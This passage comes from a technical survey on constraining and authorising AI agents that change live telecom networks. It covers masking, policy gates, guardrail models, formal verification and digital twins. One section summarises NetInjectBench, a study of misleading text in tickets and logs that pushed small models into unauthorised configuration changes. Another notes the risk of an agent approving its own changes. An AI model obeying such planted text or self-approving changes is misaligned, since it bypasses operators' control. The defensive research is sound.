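| Download speed at the 10th percentile, emergency | 0.280 Mbit/s | 0.336 Mbit/s |
| Download speed at the 90th percentile, emergency | 2.230 Mbit/s | 1.080 Mbit/s |
| Ratio of the two | 7.96 | 3.21 |
| Samples below 0.1 Mbit/s, first 300 seconds | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| Time in one cell at the 90th percentile, emergency | 43 s | 53 s |
| Download speed at the 20th percentile, recovery | 0.298 Mbit/s | 0.370 Mbit/s |
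| Incident zone's share of download traffic, recovery | 17% | 44% |

Slow users' speeds rose by 20% in the emergency, while the speed at the 90th percentile fell by more than half. *Agentic Open RAN* presents this as an intended trade-off for fairness. Most of the improvement in the ratio of fast to slow speeds came from slowing the fast users. If they had kept their speed, the ratio would have fallen only to about 6.6. One user at the edge of a cell went from under 0.2 Mbit/s to between 10 and 12, far above the target range of 0.3 to 0.8. The policies set a minimum speed but no maximum, so they did not prevent this.

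The test compared all of A1GENT with a baseline that had no load balancing, so the gains could have come mostly from the xApps' ordinary rules rather than the language model. The researchers also switched off the function that lets a phone pick a new cell after losing its connection. That probably hurt the baseline more, since A1GENT could still move a stranded phone. Still, the results show that a controller can improve service for the slowest users within narrow limits, at least in a small simulation.

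### When separate ranges are not enough

Suppose three slices share 100 resource blocks and each may take up to 50. Three requests for 50 would each pass their own range check, but they total 150. If requests were spread evenly across their ranges, about one combination in six would exceed 100. The operator therefore needs a joint constraint, a rule about several settings together, which in this case limits the sum of the three allocations to 100.

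The operator could avoid a joint constraint by capping each slice at 33 blocks. Three slices can then receive at most 99 blocks in total, even if three separate controllers manage them. But when one slice needs 50 blocks and the others need 10 each, the busy slice gets only 33 while 47 blocks go unused.

With a joint constraint, the software needs a rule for handling a request for 150. It could refuse the whole request and leave the old allocation in place. It could scale every slice down to 33, but that might leave an emergency slice short of the 40 it needs. Or it could give the emergency slice its full request and split the remaining 50 between the others. Each option keeps the total within the limit, so the operator has to choose between them in advance.

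### Constrained generation

A language model writes its answer in tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained generation removes the forbidden tokens before the model picks one. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a formal grammar defines all valid outputs and the software masks any token that would provably lead outside it. This stops the model from inventing a field or an operation, but the model can still choose the wrong one. In Li and colleagues' test, the small model produced valid policies that were nearly always wrong.

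Ordinary grammar-based methods can't enforce the 100-block rule because they don't keep a running total. *Just-in-Time Logic Enforcement* (Hè and Apostolaki, 2025) puts a constraint solver inside the generation process to enforce such rules. Its system, LeJIT, uses the solver to find which values can still lead to a valid answer, then lets the model choose among them digit by digit.

In one illustration, a model has to reconstruct traffic in five short intervals from one coarse measurement. The total must be 100, no interval can exceed 60, and at least one must reach 30 because the network recorded congestion. Without constraints, the model outputs 20, 15, 25, 70 and 8. The fourth value is too high, and the total is 138. Clamping 70 to 60 would fix the first error but leave a total of 128.

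LeJIT intervenes after the first three values, which add up to 60. The last two must add up to 40 and at least one of them must be 30 or more, so the fourth value must be between 0 and 10 or between 30 and 40. The model chooses 39, which leaves 1 as the only possible fifth value.

Hè and Apostolaki tested LeJIT on more than 30,000 reconstructions of data-centre traffic, using a GPT-2 model that they trained for the purpose and 716 rules:

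| Method | Rule violations | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 18% | 1.2 hours |
| GPT-2 with invalid answers discarded until one passes | 0% | Over 2 days |
| LeJIT with four hand-written rules | 7% | 5.1 hours |
| LeJIT with all 716 rules | 0% | 5.0 hours |

LeJIT with all 716 rules took about 0.6 seconds per answer on average, compared with 0.15 for GPT-2 alone. That is acceptable for an rApp but uncomfortably close to the one-second limit of the faster controller, and larger models would take longer. The test also involved only reconstructing measurements, and nobody's service depended on the answers.

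The same method could divide the 100 blocks among slices, but the order of the fields would then matter. If the model gives 50 blocks to each of the first two slices, the solver forces the third to zero, which is valid but could be disastrous. Setting a minimum of 20 blocks per slice prevents this. If the first slice gets 50, the solver reserves 20 for the third and limits the second to 30.

The 7% figure for LeJIT with hand-written rules shows that a solver guarantees only the rules it is given. In *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) tried to improve coverage by learning rules from network data, then using a language model, GPT-4.1, to discard meaningless rules. In tests, GPT-4.1 let few meaningless rules through, but it also discarded roughly a quarter or more of the useful ones. The finished system broke no benchmark rules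 on three of its four datasets. The exception was MAWI, an archive of internet traffic, where the system had failed to learn six long protocol rules.

Learned rules also describe how a network has behaved, which may differ from what its operator permits. If past controllers often loaded cells to 95%, no learned rule would set a limit of 80%, so operators still have to write such limits themselves.

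### Action masking

Many of the learned controllers in radio networks choose from a list of actions and write no text. Engineers can restrict them with action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the list before each choice. In *Towards Scalable O-RAN Resource Management* (2025), the mask acts on the controller's raw scores before the software converts them into probabilities, so a forbidden action ends up with a probability of exactly zero. If P(a) is the original probability of action a, and M(a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is:

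P′(a) = P(a) × M(a) ÷ the sum of P × M over all actions

Suppose a controller gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to moving a phone to cells A, B and C, and cell B is full. The mask removes B and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.7, which gives 0.71 for A and 0.29 for C. If every action is forbidden, the sum is zero and the division fails, so the list needs an action that is always allowed, such as staying in the current cell. Staying can still cause harm, since a phone might be leaving its cell's coverage when every neighbour is full.

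*TARMM* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used masks on a live indoor 5G network with five cells. Its controller learns by trial and error, so without masks it might try sending a phone to a distant cell. The masks only let it move a phone to a cell that the phone has reported detecting, whose signal is above a minimum and whose load is below a threshold. In busy cells, 95% of test messages made the round trip within 185 milliseconds, compared with 607 milliseconds under the standard handover rule and 264 under the better of two earlier learned methods. These figures are for the whole system, which also predicts network conditions and reserves capacity before a phone arrives, so they don't measure the effect of masking alone.

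Masks can have the same weakness as separate ranges. Yan and colleagues treat each phone as a separate decision-maker, and their load mask checks how busy a cell is now. If the threshold is 80% and a cell is at 78%, five phones that each add 1% could all pass the check at the same time and push the cell to 83%. The mask would not prevent this, though the cell's own admission control might refuse some of the phones.

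One remedy is to have a single controller choose a combination of changes and to mask whole combinations. Delavari and Farooq (2026), in *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing*, simulated a base station under radio jamming, with a reserve of 18 resource blocks for two slices. Every 10 milliseconds, the controller can change each slice's share of the reserve by −9, −3, −1, 0, 1, 3 or 9 blocks, which gives 49 possible pairs of changes. If the slices already hold 15 reserve blocks between them, either one can take three more, but a mask on pairs can forbid both from doing so at once, since that would exceed the reserve.

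In the simulation, the masked controller kept delays low on the slice for urgent traffic as the number of jammed blocks rose from 5 to 20. It also used less of the reserve than a rule that simply replaced the jammed blocks.

Delavari and Farooq's problem statement also limits how much of the reserve the slices can use over a whole run, but the conditions they list for the mask concern only the current step: slice quotas, available capacity and blocks already borrowed. The controller learns to save from a small penalty for using the reserve, which they waive whenever either slice misses its target by more than a small margin. A long attack could therefore use far more of the reserve than the operator planned. To enforce the budget as a hard limit, the mask would have to track total use and remove every action that would push it over the budget.

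## Deciding whether a proposed action is authorised

An operator may have forbidden a change even if it is within every limit on value, pace and total. Suppose a model proposes relieving congestion in Cell 7 by raising its handover bias towards Cell 8 from 2 to 3 dB. This is within the permitted range and maximum step. But the operator may have frozen all changes near a stadium until a match ends, engineers may be repairing Cell 8, or the model may be assigned to a different district. Checking the new value against the limits would not detect any of these problems.

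Access to a tool also doesn't establish that an action is authorised. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish what an agent can call from what it may do. They also distinguish evidence from authority. A maintenance log can be evidence that Cell 8 has spare capacity, but it can't authorise a change, however convincing it is, because the operator never gave it that role.

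How much permission a task needs depends on the plan. Raising one bias and retuning the antennas at three sites might both bring delay under 15 ms, but the second plan needs far more access. If the operator starts from that plan and trims the permissions to fit it, every remaining permission is necessary for the plan, though most are unnecessary for the task. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the planner to look first for a plan π that is good enough for the goal and satisfies

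A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set the agent already has. Only if no such plan exists should the agent ask for more.

### One change, from request to command

The NGMN Alliance wants every agent to have an identity it can prove and a narrow role. The identity stays the same for the agent's whole life, so that the operator can link past actions to the right agent. Access to equipment should be brief and cover only what the task needs, a principle called least privilege. With illustrative details, the change to Cell 7 would go like this:

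1. The agent turns the intent into a specific action: set the bias from Cell 7 towards Cell 8 to 3 dB. It shows that its role covers this action and receives access that expires in five minutes.
2. The input guardrail rejects the request if it can't identify the agent, or if the request names a cell that doesn't exist.
3. The policy engine compares the action with the operator's policies, such as the freeze around the stadium.
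4. The output guardrail checks the finished command. If the model has written Cell 18 instead of Cell 8, the command stops here.
5. The access expires, so no unused permission remains for another task or an intruder.

The fourth step is necessary because the policy engine evaluates an intended action, but the base station receives a command that may not match it. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that addresses this mismatch by identifying the exact target before deciding whether to authorise the action, then checking at the moment of use that the operation reaches that target.

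Permissions can also lose detail between systems. Suppose the operator approves one bias on one pair of cells, but the access system turns this into a credential for changing handover settings in general. The base station can verify that credential correctly and still accept a change to any cell. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects that those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The controls must not allow anything that the policy forbids. They may block some changes that it permits, which wastes work but doesn't violate the policy.

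It is unclear how many operators have taken even the first step. In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, an interview from August 2026, the NGMN Alliance says it can't tell how widely operators already use agent identities. Its review found that present frameworks don't define how to manage identities across domains. At the DTW Ignite 2026 event, TM Forum members demonstrated a system that verified agents' identities, enforced policies while the agents ran and collected evidence of what they did. TM Forum gives no error rates or delays for the system.

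### Policies at the agent gateway

An operator may be unable to inspect or change an agent that another company built. *Agent Gateway Policy Control Model* (Zhao, Pang and Zhang, 2026) therefore puts the controls in an agent gateway, software that handles an agent's interactions with other agents, tools and models. The operator can control how the gateway treats each interaction, but not the agent's reasoning, prompts or memory. The proposal comes from the operator China Unicom and is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the IETF has not made a standard.

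One example is a policy that limits Agent A to 10 Mbit/s. Network equipment recognises addresses and ports, not agents, and an agent may reconnect elsewhere or share an address with others. The gateway therefore keeps a binding, a record that links the agent to its current session, address and port. Each binding includes enough information to show whether it is still valid. If the equipment can't distinguish Agent A's traffic from other traffic, the gateway must not report the limit as active.

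The gateway gives each policy a status: pending, active, partially active, stale, failed or withdrawn. The operator can then tell whether a configured policy is actually working. The draft forbids basing a security decision solely on an unverified agent identifier unless the operator explicitly allows it. The gateway must resolve conflicts between policies by a deterministic procedure. If a binding is missing or out of date, access rules should block the interaction (fail closed), but resource limits may continue on a best-effort basis.

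An access rule in the draft's data model consists of a source, a destination and an action such as permit or deny. Such a rule can keep a trial agent away from the radio controller, but it can't specify that an agent may set one particular bias to 3 dB. It also covers only interactions that pass through the gateway. The operator needs a separate check on the content of each change.

### The gate's rule

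A policy gate makes that check at the moment of execution. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, specify one for configuration changes. It treats the model's output as a proposal and compares it with an approval record from a system that the model's input text can't alter:

allow = (tool = approved tool) AND (device = approved device) AND (change = approved change) AND (status = approved) AND (maintenance window is open) AND (change number is present)

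For Cell 7, the check might look like this:

| Condition | Approval record | Proposal | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Apply a configuration change | The same | Yes |
| Device | Base station for Cell 7 | The same | Yes |
| Exact change | Set the bias towards Cell 8 to 3 dB | The same | Yes |
| Status | Approved | | Yes |
| Maintenance window | 02:00 to 04:00 | Arrives at 04:10 | No |
| Change number | 1042 | | Yes |

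If any condition fails, the gate blocks the change and substitutes a harmless action. It first tries to fetch logs, then to collect measurements, search the written procedures or open an incident ticket.

The rule requires a change number but does not check what the number refers to or what the current setting is. If another controller has raised the bias to 5 dB since the engineer approved the change, setting it to 3 dB reduces it, though the engineer expected an increase. The operator could add a condition that the current value still matches the one the engineer saw.

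An approval can also be valid but already used. If the agent sends "raise the bias by 1 dB", gets no reply and sends it again, the bias may rise by 2 dB. Setting an absolute value avoids this problem. A more general remedy is to give the operation an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the equipment can recognise a repeat. However, Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan with a different tool, in which case nothing links the second attempt to the first. A similar problem arises when two agents each have permission for one change but the operator wanted only one in total. The gate has to check the shared allowance and reserve part of it in a single step, or both agents could claim the one permitted change.

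No engineer can approve every change in a loop that adjusts biases every few seconds. The operator can instead approve a set of changes, such as any bias from −3 to 3 dB in 30 named cells until 18:00, and the gate can check that each proposed change is in that set. This check is as deterministic as requiring an exact match with an approved change, but it allows changes that nobody has reviewed individually.

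### NetInjectBench

Shayoni and colleagues also tested whether misleading text in tickets, logs and similar material could lead a model to take an unauthorised action. Of their 130 scenarios, 80 contained such text, 40 were ordinary tasks and ten were configuration changes with valid approvals. In each trial, one of three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B or Mistral-7B) chose one of six simulated tools. There were 240 attack trials and 30 trials with approved changes.

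The researchers compared seven arrangements. Three relied on instructions in the prompt. In another, a second call to the same model judged the proposed action. Another used a static allowlist that permitted every tool except the one that changes configurations.

| Arrangement | Unsafe actions, attack trials | Useful actions, attack trials | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 16.7% | 30 of 30 |
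| Safety instructions | 25.6% | 72.7% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions, repeated after the text | 21.7% | 75.0% | Not tested |
| Text marked as untrusted | 18.3% | 77.5% | Not tested |
| Second model call as judge | 10.0% | 84.6% | Not tested |
| Static allowlist | 5.0% | 94.2% | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 99.2% | 30 of 30 |

The effect of prompt instructions varied widely between models. With the basic safety instructions, Llama still took an unsafe action in 4% of attack trials, Mistral in 9% and Qwen in 64%. An operator that switches models could therefore lose most of its protection even if the prompt stays the same. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to current ones.

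The judge saw the task, the proposed action and a general policy on tools, but not the approval record, so it could not know whether anyone had approved the change. It let through unsafe actions in 29% of Qwen's trials and none of Llama's. This result is a good reason not to use a judge that lacks the relevant facts, but it doesn't show how a model that could see the approval record would compare with the gate.

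The allowlist was the second-best defence in the attack trials, but it also blocked all 30 approved changes, so an operator using it could not carry out any planned change through the agent. The 12 unsafe actions it allowed in the attack trials were all requests for the network's internal topology, which is sensitive. It left the topology tool open because it guarded only against changes. The policy gate blocked these requests because it also has rules for sensitive reads.

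### What zero failures can prove

Zero failures in 240 trials doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. Shayoni and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of rates that fits a count. When there are no failures in n trials, its upper limit is

z² ÷ (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the 240 attack trials this gives 3.84 ÷ 243.84, or about 1.6%. For wrongly blocked changes there were only 30 trials, and the limit is 3.84 ÷ 33.84, or about 11%. A gate that wrongly blocked one legitimate change in 30 would still get a perfect score on this test about 36% of the time. At one in nine, the chance of a perfect score falls to about 3%.

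Even these limits are somewhat too low, because they treat every trial as independent. The 240 trials are 80 scenarios given to three models, and the 30 trials are ten approved changes given to the same models. If each scenario or change would produce the same result with all three models, the effective sample sizes are 80 and ten, and the limits rise to 4.6% and 28%.

For a deterministic gate, though, the number of trials matters less than what they contain. None of the attack scenarios had a matching approval record, so a working gate would block every configuration change, whatever the model wrote, and would do the same in another 10,000 scenarios of that kind. Shayoni and colleagues tested the software separately with 100 approval checks. It allowed the ten valid ones and blocked the other 90, each of which had one or two wrong fields. This confirms that they programmed the rule correctly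 for those errors.

Neither test measures how often real approval records are wrong. The researchers assume that attackers can write in the material the model reads but can't alter the approval records. The gate will allow a bad change if an engineer approves the wrong device, a maintenance window stays open by mistake, or an intruder gets into the change-management system. If a record names the wrong device and the proposal matches it, no improvement to the gate's logic would catch the error.

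Operators therefore have to protect the approval system at least as carefully as the gate. One of the benchmark's six tools opens incident tickets, which is harmless in the benchmark. In a real network, an agent could in effect approve its own proposal if a ticket could become an approved change without independent confirmation. Operators must not let the agent, or any software it can direct, create approvals. Even a genuine approval doesn't prove that the change will work, which is a reason to simulate it first.

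### Fixed rules or a model that reads policies

Operators write many of their policies in ordinary language, and turning them into conditions takes work. A guardrail model avoids that work by checking each proposed action against the policy text. Operators can then change the policy without retraining the model.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested how faithfully such models follow the text. They gave each model a list of rules and some content, mostly conversations with chatbots, and asked whether the content broke any of the rules. They then shuffled the list, which should not change the verdict. In another test, they removed only the rule the content had broken, which should change the verdict from unsafe to safe.

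| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Verdict changed correctly after removal | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 64% | 0.24 s |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.3% | 77.7% | 82% | 8.4 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 36% | 1.3 s |

DynaGuard-8B is the only one of the three built specifically to enforce custom policies, and it did worst on both tests. It seems to have learned what unsafe content usually looks like and to give too little weight to the rules it is given. If an operator lifts a ban, such a guardrail could keep enforcing it. The outcome of fixed rules can also depend on their order, for example when the first matching rule applies, but an engineer can predict the effect.

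Written-out reasoning made Qwen much more reliable but about 35 times slower. The researchers designed the Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) to keep this reliability without the delay. It reasons in ten internal steps that it never turns into words, four on what the request is meant to achieve and six on which rules apply. It then outputs only a verdict and the numbers of any broken rules. During training, the researchers avoided showing it the same list of rules twice so that it could not memorise the rules' positions.

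LPG took 0.75 seconds on average, about 11 times faster than Qwen with written reasoning. Its accuracy is less impressive than its 84.5% average suggests. On the benchmark with shuffled lists and removed rules, it scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. LPG had a large lead, 97% to 82%, on GuardSet-X, but it had trained on other examples from that dataset. LPG is a smaller and faster guardrail, but it still does not reliably follow a changed list.

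Timing also favours fixed rules. A check that takes 0.75 seconds uses most of the one-second limit for a near-real-time loop, though an rApp could wait for it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds across 1,000 decisions for a deterministic authorisation check. The documentation for Microsoft's agent-control toolkit describes policy checks that take less than a millisecond. The gap is too wide for differences in hardware and tasks to explain all of it.

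A fast gate is still only as strict as its policy. *Before the Tool Call* also describes a contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk a model into forbidden actions. They succeeded about three-quarters of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group facing a restrictive policy failed in all 879 attempts.

Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026) rules out using a language model to allow or deny an action at runtime because these decisions must be reproducible, explainable and efficient enough to make before every action. Microsoft accepts that any reasoning about loosely worded text must therefore happen elsewhere, for example when people draft policies or review what a trial version of a policy would have blocked.

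How much work a policy change takes depends on the kind of change. Fixed rules are better for a new date, threshold or list of devices. The edit applies to the next command, and the operator can replay last month's commands to see which decisions would change. Fixed rules work poorly when a policy depends on something the gate has no field for. To enforce "avoid disturbing the hospital", someone has to decide which cells serve the hospital, what counts as a disturbance and where the gate will get that information. A guardrail model can apply the sentence the same day, but it has to infer these details, and what it infers may depend on where the sentence appears in the list of policies.

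*ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to fill in specific fields, such as whether a value came from the user or from an untrusted email, and then applies fixed rules to make the decision. An action runs only if it is within the minimum permissions for the task and breaks no security rule. A wrong field can still cause a wrong decision, but an engineer can find and correct the mistake, which is hard to do when a model gives only a verdict.

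Fixed rules should give the final permission for changes to a live network, given how often the guardrail models misread a list. An operator that also wants a model's judgement can let the model block changes but never approve them. The model's mistakes would then delay legitimate work but not authorise any changes. At the error rates Li, Zhao and Xiao measured, those delays could be frequent.

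## Checking a change before it is applied

An authorised change can still do damage, for example by creating a routing loop. Operators can test a change before applying it in two main ways. Formal verification uses the configuration to determine where packets can and cannot go. A digital twin estimates how the change will affect measurements such as delay and throughput.

### Invariants over all packets

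A network invariant is a property that has to stay true whatever else changes. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, define four common ones. The routing tables and access rules in force determine where each device sends a given class of traffic next. Following those steps from a source s gives a path, and each invariant is a statement about that path:

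- Reachability: the path ends at the destination t, without a drop or a loop.
- Isolation: traffic from s does not reach t.
- Waypoint: traffic reaches t and passes through a chosen device, such as a firewall, on the way.
- Loop freedom: the path visits no device twice.

An operator needs several of these properties at once. For example, a packet caught in a loop never reaches t, so it satisfies isolation but still wastes capacity.

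The tool works with sets of packets because there are too many possible packets to try individually. The addresses, ports and protocol number of a basic IPv4 packet take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10^31 combinations. The tool starts with the set of all packets that fit the question and splits it wherever a rule treats some of them differently. It then follows each part from device to device until the network delivers it, drops it or sends it in a loop. The number of parts usually stays manageable because many packets get identical treatment.

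The forwarding tables that a proposed change would create don't exist yet, so checking the change requires first deriving the forwarding behaviour from the configuration. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) distinguishes data-plane verification, which checks how the network forwards packets, from control-plane verification, which checks what forwarding a configuration will produce. *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025) explains that Batfish, a well-known verification tool, translates configuration files into a logical language and derives the forwarding behaviour from it.

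### An access rule that breaks isolation

Suppose guests at an operator's office use the addresses 10.1.1.0 to 10.1.1.127, and field engineers use 10.1.1.128 to 10.1.1.255. Neither group can reach the server at 10.9.9.5, which manages base stations. The operator asks a model to let the engineers connect to it on port 443, but a standing policy requires that guests never reach it. The model adds a rule at the top of the router's list, and the router applies the first rule that matches:

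| Rule | Source | Destination | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10.1.1.0 to 10.1.1.255 | 10.9.9.5 | 443 | Permit |
| 1 | 10.1.1.0 to 10.1.1.255 | 10.9.9.5 | Any | Deny |
| 2 | Any | Any | Any | Permit |

The tool starts with the packets that the policy forbids, which are those from any of 128 guest addresses to any of 65,536 ports on the server, about 8.4 million combinations. The new rule permits 128 of them, one per guest address, and rule 1 blocks the rest. The change fails the isolation check because some forbidden packets get through. A thousand random test packets from guests to the server would have had about a 1.5% chance of finding this fault.

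The tool then returns a counterexample, a specific packet that breaks the invariant. Here, the new rule permits a packet from 10.1.1.17 to 10.9.9.5 on port 443. This gives the model much more information than "check failed" would. The model can then narrow the rule's source range to 10.1.1.128–10.1.1.255 and rerun the check, which now finds no forbidden packet that gets through.

Deleting the new rule would also have restored isolation, so the tool has to check that the engineers can reach the server. It can also compare the network before and after the change. Batfish does this with a differential reachability query, which *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes as computing how the places a packet can reach differ between two networks. Here the only difference should be that the engineers can now reach the server on port 443.

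*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) describes a language-model agent that edits router configurations and runs a verifier, which reports how much the edits fixed and whether they broke anything that used to work. The agent can then try again or undo every edit since the last successful check.

A counterexample shows where an invariant fails, but the mistake may be elsewhere. In a worked example in *CB-VER* (2026), the counterexample identifies a link where a network accepts a route that has one required label but lacks another. The operator fixes the problem by changing the configuration on two other links.

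Even a correct proof covers only what the tool models. Bilal and colleagues list what can still go wrong: state missing from the model, outdated evidence, a defect in the checker, or equipment that fails to carry out the command. Reachability checks also don't measure how busy a link is, so the engineers' connection could pass every check above and still be too slow to use.

### NetInspector

A verification tool needs a precise query, but operators often state what they want in ordinary language. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested whether language models could detect when a new intent conflicts with an existing security policy. On their own, the models missed between 32% and 58% of conflicts, even with examples or extra training. A conventional classifier missed only 6%, but when the wording and services changed, its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from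 about 0.85 to 0.55.

The models mostly lacked facts about the network. "Allow this computer" conflicts with "block the dormitories" only if the computer is in a dormitory, and neither sentence contains that information. NetInspector therefore keeps a store of the network's state and makes the model consult it. The store holds a map of devices and links, a list of access rules in order of priority, and the bandwidth limits.

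The store is updated as new rules are added and the network changes. Each update takes effect as a whole and creates a new version, so a lookup never returns a half-finished change. The network can still change between the verdict and the deployment, so an operator could record the version used for each verdict and repeat the check if the relevant facts have changed since.

Zhang, Hu and Gu built a benchmark of 2,224 cases, of which 437 were conflicts. Their breakdown by type accounts for 400 of these:

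| Conflict | What it looks like | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | One policy allows traffic that another denies | 57 |
| Hierarchical | A rule for one computer contradicts a rule for its group | 63 |
| Synonym | One policy allows "ssh" and another blocks "secure shell", the same service | 53 |
| Path | Two policies require incompatible chains of firewalls or monitors for the same traffic | 87 |
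| Time | Contradictory rules apply to the same group during overlapping hours | 50 |
| Quality of service | Bandwidth commitments exceed what a link can carry | 90 |

The model has six tools for looking up facts. They list the members of a group, find the shortest path between two points, check whether a device such as a firewall is on a path, find the access rule that applies, look up a bandwidth limit, and test whether two time periods overlap. The software rejects badly formed requests and accepts a verdict only after at least one lookup. The path tool can return a path that traffic never takes, because traffic follows the operator's routing policy, which may not choose the shortest path.

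The researchers compared a simple prompt, a prompt containing the raw network data, and the full system with tools. Each cell gives missed conflicts out of 437, then false alarms out of 1,787:

| Model | Simple prompt | Data in the prompt | With tools | Time per check with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 / 57 | 23 / 144 | 19 / 29 | 8.0 s |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 / 5 | 49 / 68 | 53 / 24 | 16.9 s |
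| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 / 11 | 87 / 72 | 66 / 56 | 7.0 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 / 83 | 76 / 135 | 84 / 80 | 10.5 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 / 573 | 105 / 154 | 116 / 83 | 2.0 s |

Zhang, Hu and Gu put NetInspector's miss rate at about 3%, but the rates here range from 4.3% (19 of 437) to 27%. For most models, the largest drop in misses came from giving them the data at all. Compared with putting the data in the prompt, using the tools reduced false alarms for all five models but slightly increased misses for three. An operator that cares most about missed conflicts should choose a model that misses few of them rather than rely on the tools to make up for a weak one.

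The researchers argue that their design replaces confident wrong answers with requests for more data. In one case, the first intent guarantees the dormitories at least 40 Mbps and the second caps them at 60 Mbps. Without tools, the model classifies the two as compatible because 40 is less than 60, whereas with tools it first looks up the dormitories' capacity.

This is safer than guessing, but the model must still eventually answer "conflict" or "safe". It has no verdict for insufficient information, so it labels any conflict it misses "safe". It can also apply a bad rule to good data. Under NetInspector's instructions, it adds a group's guarantee and cap, and declares a conflict if the total reaches the link's capacity. By that rule, a 40 Mbps guarantee and a 60 Mbps cap conflict on a 100 Mbps link, although a group that never uses more than 60 Mbps could easily have its guaranteed 40.

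NetInspector took between 22 and 107 seconds, depending on the model, to check an intent against 100 policies. It took that long even though a filter first removes about 90% of the comparisons by discarding policies that name nothing in common with the new intent. The researchers measured how many checks the filter saved but not how many conflicts it missed. If it compares names as written, it would miss the conflict between the computer and the dormitories, which is the kind these tools are meant to find.

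### A trial run on a digital twin

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations*, describe how an agent could use a twin to test a configuration change. Their proposal is a working draft for the network management group of the Internet Research Task Force, with authors from Huawei, three operators and a university. The procedure has four steps:

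1. The operator describes the change in ordinary language.
2. The agent checks the operator's identity and permissions, then generates one or more possible configurations.
3. A validation agent checks the configuration's syntax and meaning, and the twin simulates its effects from the current state of the network. The twin's report can include a suggested fix if the change fails.
4. The agent sends a plan to the operator and applies it after approval.

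A failed trial can also add a constraint that stops the optimiser from proposing the same configuration again, as in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), which concerns data centres.

*Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar procedure at Cisco and the operator Swisscom. Aether's agents plan the tests, and its digital twin runs them using Batfish and traffic simulators. In eight scenarios, each with one good and one faulty change, Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes. But only 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty, so it also blocked about half the good ones. Good changes are far more common on a real network. If one change in 20 were faulty and Aether blocked good and faulty changes at the same rates as in the test, fewer than one in ten of the changes it blocked would be faulty.

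The researchers tested Aether on two faulty changes that had caused real incidents at a large internet provider, reproducing them on a laboratory network of 25 routers. Aether rejected both in every run, in about six minutes on average. In one of the changes, a new router advertised a block of addresses but lacked routes to some of them. Other routers split the traffic between it and an older router, and half the connections failed, so a simple connection test would have passed half the time.

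Radio controllers can't wait six minutes. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTwin*, built a twin for xApps, in which a fast prediction model estimates the effect of each action without running a new simulation. If ŷ is the predicted measurement, q a margin based on recent prediction errors, and S the operator's safe region, the basic rule for a single measurement is:

allow if every value from ŷ − q to ŷ + q is in S

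Suppose the limit on delay is 15 ms and the twin predicts 13 ms. With a margin of 1.5 ms, the highest plausible delay is 14.5 ms, so the twin allows the action. If recent predictions have been less accurate and the margin is 3 ms, the highest plausible delay is 16 ms and the twin blocks the same action. This check takes microseconds, compared with minutes for a simulation.

The operator sets the highest acceptable rate of unsafe approvals in advance. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues tested rates from 5% to 30%, and the actual rate was at most about a tenth of the chosen one. Because of this caution, an energy-saving xApp kept only about 40% of the savings that perfect foresight would have allowed. Even so, a 5% rate would permit up to 432 unsafe approvals a day for a controller that acts every ten seconds. A twin of this kind can reduce risk within the hard limits but can't replace them.

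### How a twin misleads

Model error can vary greatly within one small network. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares a physical 5G network with its twin for two phones, each receiving 50 Mbps of test traffic. The twin overestimated throughput by 1.45% for the phone with a clear line of sight to its antenna, and underestimated it by 36.5% for the phone without one. The first phone's real and simulated connections could both carry almost all the test traffic, so the close match doesn't show whether the twin would match the real link's maximum capacity.

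A controller that relied on this twin might reject a harmless change for the second phone or give the phone capacity it didn't need. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because changes that left the phone with too little capacity would pass the check.

A digital twin can match past measurements and still model the network incorrectly, because different configurations can produce similar measurements. In OpenTwin, the estimates of one setting, the buffer size, were off by more than 100% on average. A twin with the wrong buffer size might match today's traffic but fail to predict what happens when traffic doubles.

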